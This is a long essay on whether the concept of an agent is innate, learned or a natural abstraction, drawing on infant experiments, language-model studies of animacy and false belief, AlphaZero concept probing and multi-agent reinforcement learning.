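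Another, simpler explanation is that the hand was the only moving thing revealed in the second frame. The other visible squares showed a still background, so only the hand gave the network evidence of where the object went. Testing whether a moving stick attracts as much attention would be more informative. In a small additional test without hands, the network still predicted that a heavy object would push a light one aside, and that a light one would come to rest against a heavy one. This suggests that it had learned about things that push, including hands.

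This network also couldn't be given Woodward's reaching test, because its input is only two frames less than half a second apart, with no record of which toy the hand reached for earlier. A version with a longer memory could be tested, and its designers might then write a readout for goals in the same style as the others. They could show the network a hand moving toward a ball, shift the ball, and identify the ball as the goal if the hand's predicted movement shifts too.

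A nativist could reasonably say that this procedure already contains a definition of a goal, and an empiricist could answer that it would find nothing unless the network had learned from the videos that hands follow balls. Both would have a point, so violation-of-expectation tests are preferable. They compare two prediction errors, which doesn't require anyone to define a goal for the network.

### What one label is worth

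Treger and Ullman added one piece of information about agents to a network and measured how much it helped. They used simpler versions of their icon sequences, in which a network must predict where an actor will go after two objects swap places. One network received each actor's identity, such as "girl" or "suitcase". The other also received the label "animate" or "inanimate", with no explanation of what it meant.

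| Test | With label | Without label |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar actors, 320 training examples | 100% | about 80% |
| Familiar actors, 1,280 training examples | 100% | 87% |
| New actors | 100% | 65% |

These are averages over 15 runs. The words themselves made little difference, since the researchers got similar results when they replaced them with arbitrary codes of zeros and ones. In the test with new actors, each sequence first showed what the actor did when the objects swapped places, and then introduced two new objects. The unlabelled network could have worked out the kind of actor from its response to the swap, but mostly did not.

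Treger and Ullman wrote the rule that connects the label to the behaviour, and no actor in their sequences breaks it. The label therefore supplies the one bit of information that decides between the two possible answers, and a network that has it needs to learn only what to do in each case. The perfect score on new actors is also less impressive than it sounds, because someone had already labelled them. These results are therefore weak evidence that an innate concept of animacy makes learning about agents much more efficient.

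A label like this would be less reliable in the real world, where animals sometimes change their minds and people often return to the same place. It is unclear how much the label would help then, but one could find out by adding exceptions to the sequences. The experiment shows that a very small amount of agent-specific structure can be worth more than four times as much data, provided that the world is as regular as the icons.

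The eight commercial models that the researchers compared with adults identified the actors as animate or inanimate with an average accuracy of 98%, yet five of them did no better than chance at predicting that an animate actor would follow its object. So a learner can have the category "animate" and still lack the expectation that animate things keep their goals. Someone who says that infants have an innate concept of agents should specify whether this means the category, the expectation or both. In the icon experiments, the researchers supplied the category and the network learned what followed from it.

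### When a general bias is about agents

Infants have nobody to label things for them, so an innate category needs an innate way of detecting its members. In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman built a model that used such a detector to find hands in natural videos. Hands are hard to learn without labels because they vary widely in appearance and are often not the most noticeable thing in view. The model began by detecting "mover" events, which a Technion talk abstract defines as events in which a moving image region makes a stationary region move or change after contact.

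When people handle things, the moving region is usually a hand. The model used these events as examples to learn to recognise hands by their appearance and context. It then used the same events to learn where people are looking. Weizmann Institute's *From Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts* explains that the model extracted an image of the person's face at the start of each event and learned to associate it with the direction of the contact. Afterwards it could estimate the gaze of people it had never seen almost as accurately as adults can.

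The model needed a specialised, ready-made face detector for the second task. Infants may have one too. Marcus cites a 2017 study in which late-term fetuses could distinguish upright faces from inverted ones.

The mover detector is harder to classify. Its definition involves only regions, motion and contact, so a rolling ball that knocks over a skittle satisfies it. Buckner suggests measuring how general an innate mechanism is by the range of inputs it responds to, and the detector is quite general by that measure. He also says it doesn't matter what a bias evolved for. An empiricist could therefore accept the mover detector as a general device for noticing causes.

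But counting inputs can give odd results. Buckner's example of a highly specific mechanism makes an animal dart out its tongue only at flies. Real frogs also snap at other small moving things, but few people would therefore call their prey detection a general-purpose faculty. For a frog, it is enough that most small moving things near a pond are edible. Similarly, most of the things that an infant sees moving other things are hands. Ullman has called such starting points domain-specific "proto-concepts", which seems a fair description in an infant's surroundings.

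An experiment that removes the bias and tests what the learner can no longer learn might settle this, though I would not expect a definition to. When Aw and colleagues changed how they hid the squares, their network got worse at tracking points, judging depth and outlining objects, so the original arrangement was a general bias. By contrast, removing Treger and Ullman's label would not affect a network that only had to recognise cakes and bags. If removing the mover detector damaged what a model learned about hands and gaze but not what it learned about falling and colliding objects, it would be reasonable to count the detector as innate structure for agents, even if things other than agents can trigger it.

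There is some evidence that human infants care about mover events. The three-month-olds in Liu and colleagues' experiments reacted to an inefficient reach when the hand lit up the ball by touching it, but not when the hand stopped short. But infants who saw a gloved hand pick up a ball, which is also a mover event, showed no clear reaction, so mover events can't be the whole explanation.

### How much the genes can specify

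Some empiricists argue more generally that innate concepts wouldn't fit into the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, while Buckner cites an estimate of 100 trillion adjustable connections in the brain. Even if every letter specified wiring, there would be only one bit for every 17,000 or so connections, so genes can't list the connections individually. Buckner reports the neuroscientist Anthony Zador's conclusion that genes are unlikely to encode knowledge of particular domains and more likely to specify general patterns of wiring. Aw and colleagues argue that their readouts are compact enough to pass through this "genomic bottleneck".

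Marcus nevertheless stresses that more than 90% of genes are active in brain development, and that the basic structure of a newborn's brain forms even without transmission between neurons. This is good evidence for innate structure in general, but it doesn't show that any of that structure concerns agents.

The argument from capacity works well against detailed content, because no genome could store what hands look like from every angle and in every light. It works less well against the content Spelke has in mind, since abstract ideas can be very short. The mover cue takes one sentence to state, Treger and Ullman's label is a single bit, and the core of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model is a formula that makes costly actions less likely. Spelke herself keeps her list of core systems short because she thinks an infant with many would need more information to work out which to use on a given occasion.

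A better objection to innate expectations is that a sentence like "agents take efficient paths" is short only for a reader who already knows what agents, paths and efficiency are. The genes would also have to build these concepts out of neurons, or connect the expectation to representations that the brain has not yet learned. The mover cue largely avoids this difficulty because it needs only motion and contact, which are close to raw visual input. The cues that attract newly hatched chicks, such as sudden changes of speed, also largely avoid it.

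An infant born with such a cue has it before any experience of its own, which is what the nativist claims. Saying that the species learned the cue over millions of years therefore doesn't help the empiricist. Marcus calls this one of the weakest replies he has heard, since on so broad a definition even rock formations would count as products of learning.

On balance, these considerations make an innate cue, with the expectations learned later, somewhat more likely than innate expectations. But they are not strong evidence, because Eibl-Eibesfeldt's squirrels inherited an entire nut-burying routine, so genes can encode at least some complex behavior.

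## How human text and video can hand the concept over

A network's architecture matters mainly for the question of innateness. The source of the training data matters more when judging whether "agent" is a natural abstraction, because a network may learn the concept from the people who wrote or filmed its data.

### Shared descent and independent discovery

Biologists face the same problem when two species resemble each other. Sharks and dolphins evolved their similar shape separately, so it is good evidence about what fast swimming in water requires. They also share a spine, but according to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* the spine evolved only once. That makes it much weaker evidence, and squid hunt in the same water without one.

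Concepts can be sorted by their history in the same way. A concept is convergent if several learners reached it independently. It is inherited if a learner has it because people who already had it made the learner's data, labels or tests. Both kinds may have the same content, so we can't tell which kind a network has just by checking that its concept of an agent matches ours. A concept can also be partly convergent and partly inherited, as a dolphin's body is.

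*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* draws a different distinction, between convergent and natural abstractions. It treats convergence as a fact about the learners, which doesn't by itself show that the abstraction lies in the structure of the world. It predicts that aliens who lived at roughly our scale would have categories resembling agents, paths and obstacles, and that they would also acquire "money" and "promises" if they studied Earth or trained on human data. Human data is one more shared environment on this view, so a concept that a network copied from people can still count as convergent, which makes convergence too loose a test of whether "agent" is natural.

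Some readers of the post doubted that natural and convergent abstractions differ. One said that the repeated evolution of wings and the physics that makes flight possible are two sides of the same phenomenon. Another pointed out that the most important pressures, to predict well and to save time and memory, are nearly universal. This seems right for concepts that learners reach on their own. But the post also describes a case where agreement was shallow. Image classifiers agree with people about ordinary photographs, yet a change that people can barely see makes a classifier label an apple as a toaster. When researchers trained classifiers to give consistent answers at several resolutions, the changes that still fooled the classifiers made sense to people too. For example, changing the label from "cloud" to "mountain" required adding a dark outline to the image. A network could likewise agree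 with us that people are agents and suitcases are not, and still have a rather different concept of an agent.

### What language reveals about agents

Some languages mark animate nouns explicitly. English mostly doesn't, but *When Language Models Fall in Love* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2023) explains that animacy still affects which verbs and adjectives go with which nouns. For example, "think" and "walk" go with nouns for people but not with "fork". English speakers also tend to mention the animate participant first, even if this requires the passive, as in "the boy was hit by the ball".

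A network that predicts words has to learn these habits, and in doing so it learns to sort nouns. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman trained a tiny network on an artificial language, using sentences that a computer program generated from templates. The network's internal states for animate and inanimate nouns formed separate clusters. It clearly inherited this distinction from Elman, who had specified in the templates which kinds of noun could go with which verbs.

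Models trained on ordinary text also distinguish animate from inanimate nouns. Hanna and colleagues tested ten models, from GPT-2 to LLaMA, on pairs such as "Naomi had cleaned a fork" and "That book had cleaned a fork". The models gave the sensible sentence a higher probability more than 80% of the time, about as often as people prefer it.

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked inside four models, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, to find what produces this behaviour. They used pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which they intended to call for a thing. A model passed a pair if it favoured nouns for people after the first sentence and nouns for things after the second. The models passed 45% to 50% of the 9,532 pairs, where guessing would give 25%.

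For the pairs that a model got right, the researchers then searched for the internal connections responsible. In Qwen 3, fewer than 2% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect, while the other models needed 7% to 13%. Cutting only the 20 most important connections almost eliminated the effect. These models therefore do have internal machinery that handles animacy. But when the researchers changed both the sentences and the kind of answer, from common nouns to names, this machinery alone was right only 5% to 52% of the time, while the complete models still scored 84% to 94%. The models seem to rely on several mechanisms, each tied to particular phrasings, which is roughly what one would expect from a learner that has picked up many separate habits of speech. A different search method might find something more unified, though.

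Stories teach a network that almost anything can be an agent. Hanna and colleagues tested models on 60 short stories from a Dutch experiment. In one, a girl sits next to a diamond that tells her it likes to eat erasers. By the end of the story, the models gave a higher probability to the diamond being described as "foolish" than as "valuable". Without the story, they gave "valuable" the higher probability. People's brain responses show the same reversal.

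A single verb can be enough to make a language model treat an object as animate. After "The cart noticed and was very", one model's most likely next word was "angry", but after "The telephone sighed and began to", it was "ring". Verbs for mental activities, such as "think", shifted the predictions more than verbs for physical ones, such as "walk". The models may have relied mainly on the verb and little on the noun. Hanna and colleagues cite another group's simple model that reproduces one of the story results without using the inanimate character at all. In either case, the knowledge comes from storytelling, since real carts don't get angry.

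### Verbs for thinking and knowing

Words such as "think" and "know" carry information about agents that is hard to get by watching them. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested how much of this a learner could get from language alone. In its passages, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket either while he watches or while he is out of the room. The reader then completes a sentence such as "Sean thinks the book is in the". GPT-3 favoured the right place 74.5% of the time. People who passed the attention checks were right 82.7% of the time, though they had encountered far less language than GPT-3.

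Early successes like this were often fragile. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many of the psychologist Michal Kosinski's false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis had written the 40 tasks from scratch, so the model could not have memorised them. But Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent in a classic task where someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 often failed to infer that the person would know what was inside.

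Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the passages about moved objects to 41 models with public weights. Only 14 reliably distinguished a character who had seen the move from one who had not. The average score was 56.4%, where guessing would score 50%, and the best was again 74.5%. Larger models did better. The leading commercial models would probably score higher, but the study left them out because too little is known about their training.

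Both people and models were more likely to choose the old location when the passage ended with "John thinks the book is in the" than when it ended with "John looks for the book in the", although both endings should get the same answer. The effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for models. This shared quirk is the most useful result for tracing inheritance. Trott and colleagues suggest that English speakers often say "John thinks" when they doubt that John is right, and that a learner can pick up this association from the statistics of speech.

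Models must have inherited at least the quirk about "thinks" from human speech, because a learner who discovered beliefs by watching people search for things would have no reason to acquire it. Scholars similarly use shared copying errors to work out which manuscript descends from which, since two scribes could easily both write the correct word but are unlikely to invent the same mistake. The quirk doesn't settle where the rest of the concept comes from. What the character had seen affected people more strongly than it affected any of the 41 models, so language statistics, as these models capture them, don't fully explain how people keep track of beliefs.

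### What people film, label and test

Video can convey the concept of an agent without language, because people decide where to point a camera and when to turn it on. A clip of someone making tea probably begins when she reaches for the kettle and ends when the tea is ready, so its start and end mark out a goal. The camera also follows her, so a network trained on such clips could learn that whatever stays near the middle of the picture is worth tracking before it learns anything about how agents behave. Orhan and colleagues trained one of their networks on YouTube clips selected for 700 kinds of human action.

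Agreement between video models and text models is weaker evidence of independent discovery than it appears. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) compared the two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and found that only their agreement about which items are close neighbours grows as the models become more powerful. Even this agreement could come from the people who made the data, who both film dogs next to their owners and write about them together.

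Labels are the most direct way to give a network the concept. Hein and Diepold gave their network the positions of agents, and Treger and Ullman gave theirs the category "animate". The ratings that people give a chatbot's answers in the later stages of training are a less obvious kind of label. Trott and colleagues avoided models trained on such ratings because they wanted to measure the effect of language alone.

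Tests influence which networks get credit for having a concept, though they can't put the concept into a network that has finished training. In Punzo and colleagues' test, the animate answers were all words for people, taken from a dictionary-like database, and the inanimate ones included words for events and natural phenomena. A network that grouped people with storms and floods, as things that make other things happen, would fail this test even though its grouping is sensible. Tests written by people will tend to detect the human version of a concept and miss the alternatives. This also applies to animated benchmarks, where people write the rules by which the shapes move.

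Researchers can also attribute a human category to a network that doesn't use it. They often train a small classifier, called a probe, to sort the network's internal states into categories such as "person" and "place". With enough labelled examples, a probe may succeed by exploiting weak patterns that matter little to the network. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, reduced this risk by training their probe only on whether each phrase was a named entity and letting it form up to 32 groups of its own. They then compared the groups with human labels on a scale from 0 to 1.

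The early language model ELMo produced a clear group for people, with a score of 0.81. BERT, from the same period, scored only 0.48 because it tended to group people with countries and nationalities. That grouping makes some sense, since writers often describe countries as refusing, demanding and apologising, but it may also arise because BERT splits rare names into fragments. ELMo still inherited its category from the people who wrote its training text, but the researchers did not supply it through the probe, which used no detailed labels.

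### The agent behind the words

The discussion so far treats text as a description of agents, but agents also produce text, and this gives the defender of natural abstractions a good reply. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a writer as having beliefs and desires, forming an intention that fits them, and producing words that carry it out. A language model is given only the words, but it can predict them better if it infers the writer's beliefs, desires and intention. For example, someone who writes that rutabagas are sentient probably holds other unusual beliefs, and a model that infers which ones will better predict the next paragraph.

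If Andreas is right, authors' goals are a real hidden cause of the data. A learner from another planet, given a library and no explanation of human psychology, would then have a reason to reconstruct those goals. If it did, it would have discovered agents, even though the library also contained the words "want" and "believe".

Andreas illustrates the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten statements by one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. A simple readout of the network's internal state at the fifth item identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, it produced, 89% of the time, statements that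 this type believes.

An accuracy of 98% is about the best possible if the two sets of statements are equally large and don't overlap. An author who believes everything will then draw the first five statements from a single set one time in 16, and nobody could tell such an article from the work of a more consistent author. These authors wrote a third of the articles, so even a perfect reader would be wrong about 2% of the time. The author's type also comes close to being a natural latent in Wentworth and Lorell's sense, because either half of an article nearly always reveals it, and once it is known, one half barely helps predict the other.

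The network has learned that each article has a hidden source, but it has not learned the concept of an agent. An agent is a source that picks efficient means to an end and changes its means when something gets in the way. Nothing in this encyclopedia has a goal. If we replaced the authors with three bags of printed slips and drew ten slips from a bag for each article, the data would look the same and the network would learn the same thing.

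Andreas's examples from real text have a similar gap. A network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews developed a single unit that showed whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, although nobody had given it the star ratings. Researchers could control the tone of the reviews the network wrote by fixing the unit at a high or low value. But the unit could represent a type of document, the positive review, as easily as a writer's intention. In another example, a model answered tricky questions truthfully about 38% of the time by default, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. A writer's aim seems to affect the output here, but the helpful prompt stated that aim in plain English, so the model could rely on what people say about honest professors.

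Andreas says that these experiments reveal only narrow aspects of belief and desire, not general representations of them. His argument is a good reason to expect that a sufficiently capable text predictor will model the goals of writers, but the evidence he collects doesn't yet show that any network has done so without help from the vocabulary.

### An experiment with filtered text

Learning what people say about agents and inferring the agent behind the words usually happen together, but an experimenter could separate them by training similar networks on different texts:

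| Training text | Talks about agents | Shaped by an agent's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary books and web pages | Yes | Yes |
| The same sentences, shuffled between documents | Yes | Only within each sentence |
| Records of what people did, such as drivers' routes or chess moves | No | Yes |
| Records of random routes or random legal moves | No | No |

If the networks depend on talk about agents, they should learn nearly as much from the shuffled sentences as from the ordinary books. If they can infer agents from what agents produce, the records of routes and moves should be enough for them to learn the concept, but the random records should not.

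It seems better to leave out whole documents and choose records that never mentioned agents than to delete words such as "want", "person" and "believe" from ordinary text. Deleting words would be easier, but the remaining text would still convey too much of the concept. Hanna and colleagues found that one verb can be enough to change how a model treats a cart, and Elman's network learned the category "animate" only from how words combine. The experimenter would therefore have to remove nearly every verb that requires a living subject, which would leave little readable text.

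A network trained on such records couldn't answer questions about wants and beliefs, because its training data wouldn't contain the words. Experimenters could instead use an adapted violation-of-expectation test to check for the infant's two expectations about agents. Suppose the records list the turns that delivery drivers make, and one driver goes to the same customer every morning. The experimenter closes a street and checks whether the network gives the shortest open detour a higher probability than a longer one. Next, the customer swaps addresses with a neighbour, and the experimenter checks whether the network predicts a trip to the customer's new address or the old one.

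Even if the network passed, some human influence would remain, because people laid out the streets and decided which trips to record. The network might also learn about drivers without learning anything about agents in general. A sensible next step would be to train one network on both routes and chess games, then test whether disabling whatever it uses to predict drivers' destinations also makes it worse at predicting chess players' goals.

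### How much a success is worth

The difference between these kinds of data can be put in numbers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that "agent" is a natural abstraction, after a network has learned it, are

new odds = old odds × P(learns it if natural) ÷ P(learns it if not natural).

The probabilities in this table are made up for illustration, and the last column assumes that someone starts out undecided, at 50%.

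| Training data | Learns it if natural | Learns it if not natural | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human text | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 51% |
| Human records that don't mention agents | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 67% |
| Data that people did not shape | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 88% |

The first row has almost no effect because a text model would very likely learn the concept in either case. Language models learn the concept of Wednesday, even though nothing in nature separates a Wednesday from a Thursday, because people write about Wednesdays all the time and a model that ignored them would predict text badly. If text can teach a convention like this, it could teach "agent" just as well even if the concept were merely a human habit of thought.

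Success with non-human data is more surprising, and so more informative, than success with ordinary text. One such success shifts the odds as much as 63 independent successes with text. Text models aren't independent, because they train on much the same web pages, so the hundredth one to learn about agents adds almost no evidence to the first.

People will disagree about the exact figures. Andreas could argue for lowering the 0.95, because a network trained to predict well would not form the concept if it were useless for predicting authors. But the network also has to predict what authors say about agents, and it needs the concept for that whether or not the concept is natural. The filtered records would reduce this second need, so the middle row assumes a much lower figure.

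### Children who learn language late

Children hear people talk about agents too, and some psychologists think that this talk helps children learn to attribute beliefs. Possible sources of this learning include verbs such as "know", conversational exchanges, and sentences that place one claim inside another, such as "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies".

Deaf children provide the best evidence for this. Most have hearing parents who don't know a sign language when the child is born, so the children often begin learning one late. In 1995 the psychologists Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal reported that most of the deaf children they tested, aged 8 to 13, failed a false-belief task that hearing children usually pass at 4 or 5. Deaf children whose deaf parents sign to them from birth pass at about the usual age, so deafness is not the cause. Later studies found a similar delay with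 tests that require very little language, which suggests that the late signers did not simply misunderstand the question.

Adults can show the same pattern. A new sign language emerged in Nicaragua in the 1970s and 1980s, after schools brought deaf children together for the first time. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that its first users, by then adults, had fewer signs for mental states than younger signers and were worse at predicting what someone with a false belief would do. Two years later, the first users had learned more of these signs and did better on the test. The groups were small. Late signers also miss years of conversation of every kind, so the signs may not have made the difference. Still, this is decent evidence that people need some exposure to language to fully understand false belief at the usual age.

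The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further and argues that people learn explicit mind-reading much as they learn to read print. Print is too recent an invention for people to have evolved genes for reading it, so children learn to read from adults, using abilities that evolved for other purposes. On Heyes's account, explicit mind-reading is also a cultural skill, which parents teach by talking about what people think and want. If she is right, a child's concept of belief matches a language model's because both learned it from what people say about minds, rather than each discovering it independently.

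Her claim does not easily extend to the two agent expectations. The three-month-olds who worked out what an actor was reaching for could not have learned to do so from conversation, and neither could infants who expect a plain shape to take the short way around a wall. So humans may inherit the concept of belief largely through culture, but get the simpler concept of something that pursues goals from another source.

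A concept that people learn from others can still describe something real. Nearly everyone who knows about radio waves, for example, learned about them from someone else. Similarly, even if parents have been teaching their children about beliefs for thousands of years, the first people to talk about beliefs may well have been describing something that already existed. Linguists report words for thinking and knowing in languages all over the world, which could mean that many peoples discovered beliefs separately. But these peoples also share common ancestors, who may already have had such words.

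## Whether learners reach the concept without human data

The best evidence that the concept "agent" arises independently would come from a learner with no access to human speech, film or labels. A clean test of this has four requirements:

- People did not make the data, or select it because it shows agents.
- The training task does not name agents, whether through labels such as "animate" or through an instruction to predict where "the agent" will go.
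- The learner has no part that its designers intended for modelling agents.
- The researchers look for the concept with a method that could also find a different one, as a probe trained on human categories could not.

Nobody seems to have met all four requirements for "agent". Research on chess has come closer, for a different set of concepts.

### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, the program that Marcus and Buckner disagree about, learned chess without seeing any human games. Its neural network estimates from a position who will win and how promising each move is. A search procedure uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and the network then learns to predict the moves that the search favours and the results of the games. People invented the rules, but the rules don't include the facts that a rook is worth more than a knight or that an exposed king is dangerous, so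 we can ask whether a learner would work these out from the rules alone.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts inside the network. They took positions from 100,000 human games and scored them on many concepts, using the conventional chess program Stockfish 8 and 116 definitions of their own. For each concept, they trained a linear probe to predict the score from AlphaZero's internal activity. They used the human games only to train and test the probes, and this did not change the network.

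The probes found many of the concepts in the trained network. In a longer version of the paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the probe for Stockfish's overall assessment of a position accounted for more than 75% of the variation from the tenth layer onwards after 64,000 training steps. For many concepts, the probes did poorly on the raw board position and on the untrained network, and failed completely on random labels. So self-play had made the information about these concepts much easier to read.

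The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's assessments using only the difference between the two sides' counts of each kind of piece. After about 128,000 of the million training steps, the best weights were close to the values beginners learn, such as about nine pawns for a queen. This is their most convincing result because it concerns how the network judges positions, not only what a probe can extract from it.

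AlphaZero's agreement with people has limits. As it got stronger, its internal activity became more closely related to Stockfish's measure of threats, then less so. Separate training runs could also give different results. The table shows the probability that each of four runs assigned to two replies for Black on the third move of the Ruy Lopez, a common opening.

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
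|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Many strong players consider these replies equally good, which may be why the runs could settle on either. Where one answer is better, as with the value of a queen, learners have a reason to converge. If "agent" works the same way, independent learners should agree on the parts of the concept that improve their predictions and may differ on the rest.

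### Concepts that people did not have

Probing for human concepts cannot show what else a network has learned, so Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts without labels. They compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred in a position with continuations it rejected. They looked for a simple pattern of internal activity that was stronger at every step of the preferred continuation, or weaker at every step if the plan was to avoid something.

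This produced many candidates, and two filters removed most of them. The first kept only teachable concepts. The researchers showed an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero some positions that exemplified a concept and checked whether it played better in others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter removed any concept that the researchers could reconstruct at least as well from the network's activity on human games as from its activity on AlphaZero's own games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

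Four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. At first they chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles. After studying its solutions, they chose it in 24 of 51 new ones. There was no comparison group, so they may just have learned to look for stranger moves. It is also hard to say how new the concepts are. One involves giving up the queen for a long-term advantage. Schut and colleagues say its elements were already known and only the combination was new. They also acknowledge that it isn't clear what unites the examples of this concept. The grandmaster who studied it called the idea useful but "not natural".

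The evidence that AlphaZero has concepts people lack is thus weaker than the evidence that it shares many of ours. But other networks also show signs of diverging from human concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers.

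So a learner can acquire a human concept without inheriting it, and can go on to form others. One of McGrath and colleagues' probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which they take as evidence that AlphaZero's network represents the opponent's possible moves. But this doesn't show that AlphaZero discovered the concept of an agent, because its programmers had supplied the idea of an opponent who tries to win when they built its search on the assumption that both sides choose good moves.

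### Learners that share a task with others

AlphaZero's training method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a learner is rewarded for results and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, tested whether such learners come to represent others' goals when only reward encourages it. Three simulated agents moved around a flat area with three landmarks. They earned more reward when every landmark had an agent close to it and lost some for collisions, so they had to spread out.

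After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers recorded each network's internal activity in 4,000 more. They trained a linear readout on three quarters of these episodes to predict which landmark each of the other agents would end up at, and tested it on the remaining quarter. The readout was right 50% to 70% of the time when it used the first hidden layer, compared with 33% for guessing. It was less accurate on the second hidden layer and the network's raw input, and close to chance on the output.

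I think Matiisen and colleagues go too far in concluding that the agents model each other's intentions. Each agent's network received only its own position and velocity and the current positions of the landmarks and other agents. It had no memory, so it couldn't tell which way the others were moving, let alone infer a goal from their behaviour as infants do. It could still use everyone's current positions to estimate where each agent would end up.

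Distance alone might explain much of this. An agent will often end up at the landmark nearest to it, but a linear readout can't easily identify that landmark from raw coordinates. It would do better on a hidden layer that had already combined the coordinates nonlinearly, which even an untrained layer does to some extent. Unlike McGrath and colleagues, Matiisen and colleagues did not compare their results with an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the readout's success is due to learning.

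Another of their experiments shows how agents can coordinate without paying much attention to each other. Under the standard training method, the agents settled into fixed roles. In one run, the third agent covered the third landmark in 99% of the group's successful episodes. The researchers then paired it with two simple programs that each went straight to a fixed landmark. The group covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes when the programs left the third one free, but in only 5% when they left the first free and 2% when they left the second. An agent that worked out where the others were going and chose its landmark accordingly would have done far better.

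Shuffling the agents' roles during training largely solved this problem, and the readout results come from agents trained this way. These agents must at least respond to where the others are, but they may not treat the others as having goals, since they could avoid a rolling barrel in the same way.

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents* tests learners that do have a memory.

This 2025 paper uses Overcooked, a video game in which cooks prepare soup together. Nothing in the learners' architecture favours modelling a partner. Even "blind" learners, which observe very little, delivered 9.43 soups per episode with unfamiliar partners after training with partners of varied ability. Learners trained with only one partner delivered 5.8, and a network without memory delivered 1.08.

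We can learn little about partners from the comparison with the memoryless network, because a cook who can barely see needs memory just to find the way around. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is better evidence that the learners came to adjust to their partners. But these partners differed in competence, not in goals. A cook would also have to adjust to a slow oven, so it would be worth testing whether the learners treat slow partners and slow equipment differently.

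A learner might begin by representing its own goals. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used linear probes to find plans inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The probes tested for the squares the network would later move onto and the directions it would push the boxes. Sokoban has no other agents, so the experiment can't show whether a network would predict others with the same machinery it uses to plan.

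Other recent systems start with more help. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a network learns from labels for predefined intentions, such as the intention to pick up an onion, so people supply the concept directly. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) builds in separate modules for modelling opponents. These predict the opponent's next action, what the opponent observes, the future state of the game and the learner's own future reward. The learner weights the modules by how much they help it.

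No module was the most useful in every game, and in some games predicting the learner's own reward was more informative than predicting the opponent's actions or future states. This suggests one way a learner's concept could differ from ours. If only reward matters, "thing about to harm me" may be a more useful category than "thing with a goal", and it would include falling rocks as well as predators.

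### A network for watching agents

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes a network designed to model agents. One module summarises an agent's "character" from past episodes, another summarises its "mental state" in the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict what it will do. In the experiments on goals, the agents moved around small mazes containing four objects. Each agent had fixed preferences among the objects and planned the best route.

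After watching an agent in one maze, the network could predict which object it would go to in another, with the walls and objects in different places. This resembles infants' expectation that agents keep their goals when objects move. When the researchers limited the character summary to two numbers, agents with the same favourite object had similar summaries, even if the network was trained only to predict the next step. In another experiment, a fifth of the agents were heavily penalised for moving and usually went to the nearest object. The network could often predict from a single episode whether an agent would go out of its way for its favourite.

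The modules contribute less to this than their names suggest. Rabinowitz and colleagues used the same basic design to predict agents that had no goals and moved in each direction with a fixed probability. The design therefore doesn't impose goals on every agent the network observes, and the network must have learned about goals from the data.

The researchers did identify the agents for the network. They gave it each agent's moves and grouped the episodes by individual, and the mazes contained no other moving objects. So the network never had to pick agents out from the rest of the world, which is a large part of having the concept.

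The network did find one category that nobody had asked for. Its summaries of agents that had no memory and could see only their immediate surroundings fell into two clusters. By comparing the network's predictions for each cluster, the researchers realised that one kind of agent explored by following the wall on its right and the other by following the wall on its left. Examining clusters like this is a good way to look for the concept "agent" without presupposing it.

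### Worlds that people fill with goal-seekers

Rabinowitz and colleagues built each goal-directed agent from a set of rewards and a procedure for finding the best route to them, which is almost a definition of an agent. A critic could say that the network merely recovered its designers' concept, just as Elman's network recovered the categories in his sentence templates. The same objection applies to the landmark and kitchen tasks, where designers chose the reward that every participant pursues.

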